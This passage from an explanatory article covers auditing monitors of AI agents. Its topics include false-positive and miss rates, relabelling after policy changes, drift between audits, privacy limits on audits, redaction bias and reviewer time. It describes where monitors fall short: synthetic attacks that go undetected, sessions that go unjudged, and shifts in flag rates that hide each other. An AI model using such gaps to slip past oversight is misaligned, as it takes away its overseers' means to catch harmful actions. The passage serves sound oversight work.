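The 0.4% false-positive rate for auto mode may already be out of date. Anthropic measured it on employees' tool calls, with a monitor that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has since added rules on sharing data and given the monitor more information, including the state of the code repository. These changes followed tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the monitor now misses 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic's account of the changes doesn't include a new false-positive rate. The users have also changed since auto mode became a default. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in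 most Claude apps, where people may ask for quite different things.

A new policy can change the correct label for the same behaviour. If a company forbids its agents to install software that it previously allowed, flags for installing that software are no longer false positives. Pinterest records which version of a policy and labelling prompt produced each result, and periodically relabels old samples so that figures from different periods remain comparable.

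When only the monitor changes, the evaluator can reuse a recent audit, because the labels describe the actions, not the flags. The old sampling weights still apply, but they may make the new monitor's estimated false-positive rate unsteady. In the invented example, if the new monitor flags a single audited acceptable action from the lowest band, that action counts as 100 false flags and adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate. A fresh sample of the new monitor's flags would give a steadier estimate.

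Between audits, the operator can watch the share of traffic that the monitor flags, which requires no labels. If the share rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, either the agents are behaving worse or the monitor is raising more false alarms, and reviewing a random sample of the new flags will show which. A steady share doesn't rule out an increase in false alarms, because a drop in correct flags can offset it.

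### Limits from privacy and reviewer time

An audit requires someone to read sessions, most of which gave no cause for suspicion, and some customers don't allow this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only a limited signal, such as the type of activity and its severity. The customer can investigate the alert and may choose to share the content, for instance to support an appeal. OpenAI therefore can't label a random sample itself. The customer could label one from its own records if the system reported which requests it had checked as well as which it had flagged.

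Anthropic requires business customers who use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This makes later review possible in principle, but customers give up some privacy, and reviewers would have to finish before the data is deleted.

Partial access can bias the sample. If an audit can sample only accounts that opted in, its result applies only to those accounts. Automatic redaction can have a similar effect. Snowflake removes sensitive data before its monitor reads a session, and rejects the session if a final scan still finds any. The rejected sessions probably involve passwords and keys more often than others do, and work with credentials is a common source of false positives. Snowflake records these rejections instead of counting the sessions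 as harmless, so an operator can at least see how many sessions the monitor did not judge.

Reviewer time is the other constraint. At five minutes per action, the invented audit takes about 133 hours. Reviewing the 250 flagged actions takes only 21 of those hours but provides nearly all the information about the false-positive rate. Searching for misses takes the other 112 hours. An operator with few reviewers could therefore check a sample of flags every week and spread the search for misses over several months, as long as the monitor and the traffic stay much the same.

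Language models can do much of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that the models cut Pinterest's labelling costs by more than 90% and reduce how much harmful material people see. Human reviewers still check a random part of each day's sample. These checks matter most in the lowest band, where almost everything is acceptable. If a labelling model wrongly rejected 0.1% of the acceptable actions there, the estimated number of misses in that band would rise from 100 to about 195, and the detection rate would appear to fall from 48% to 39%.
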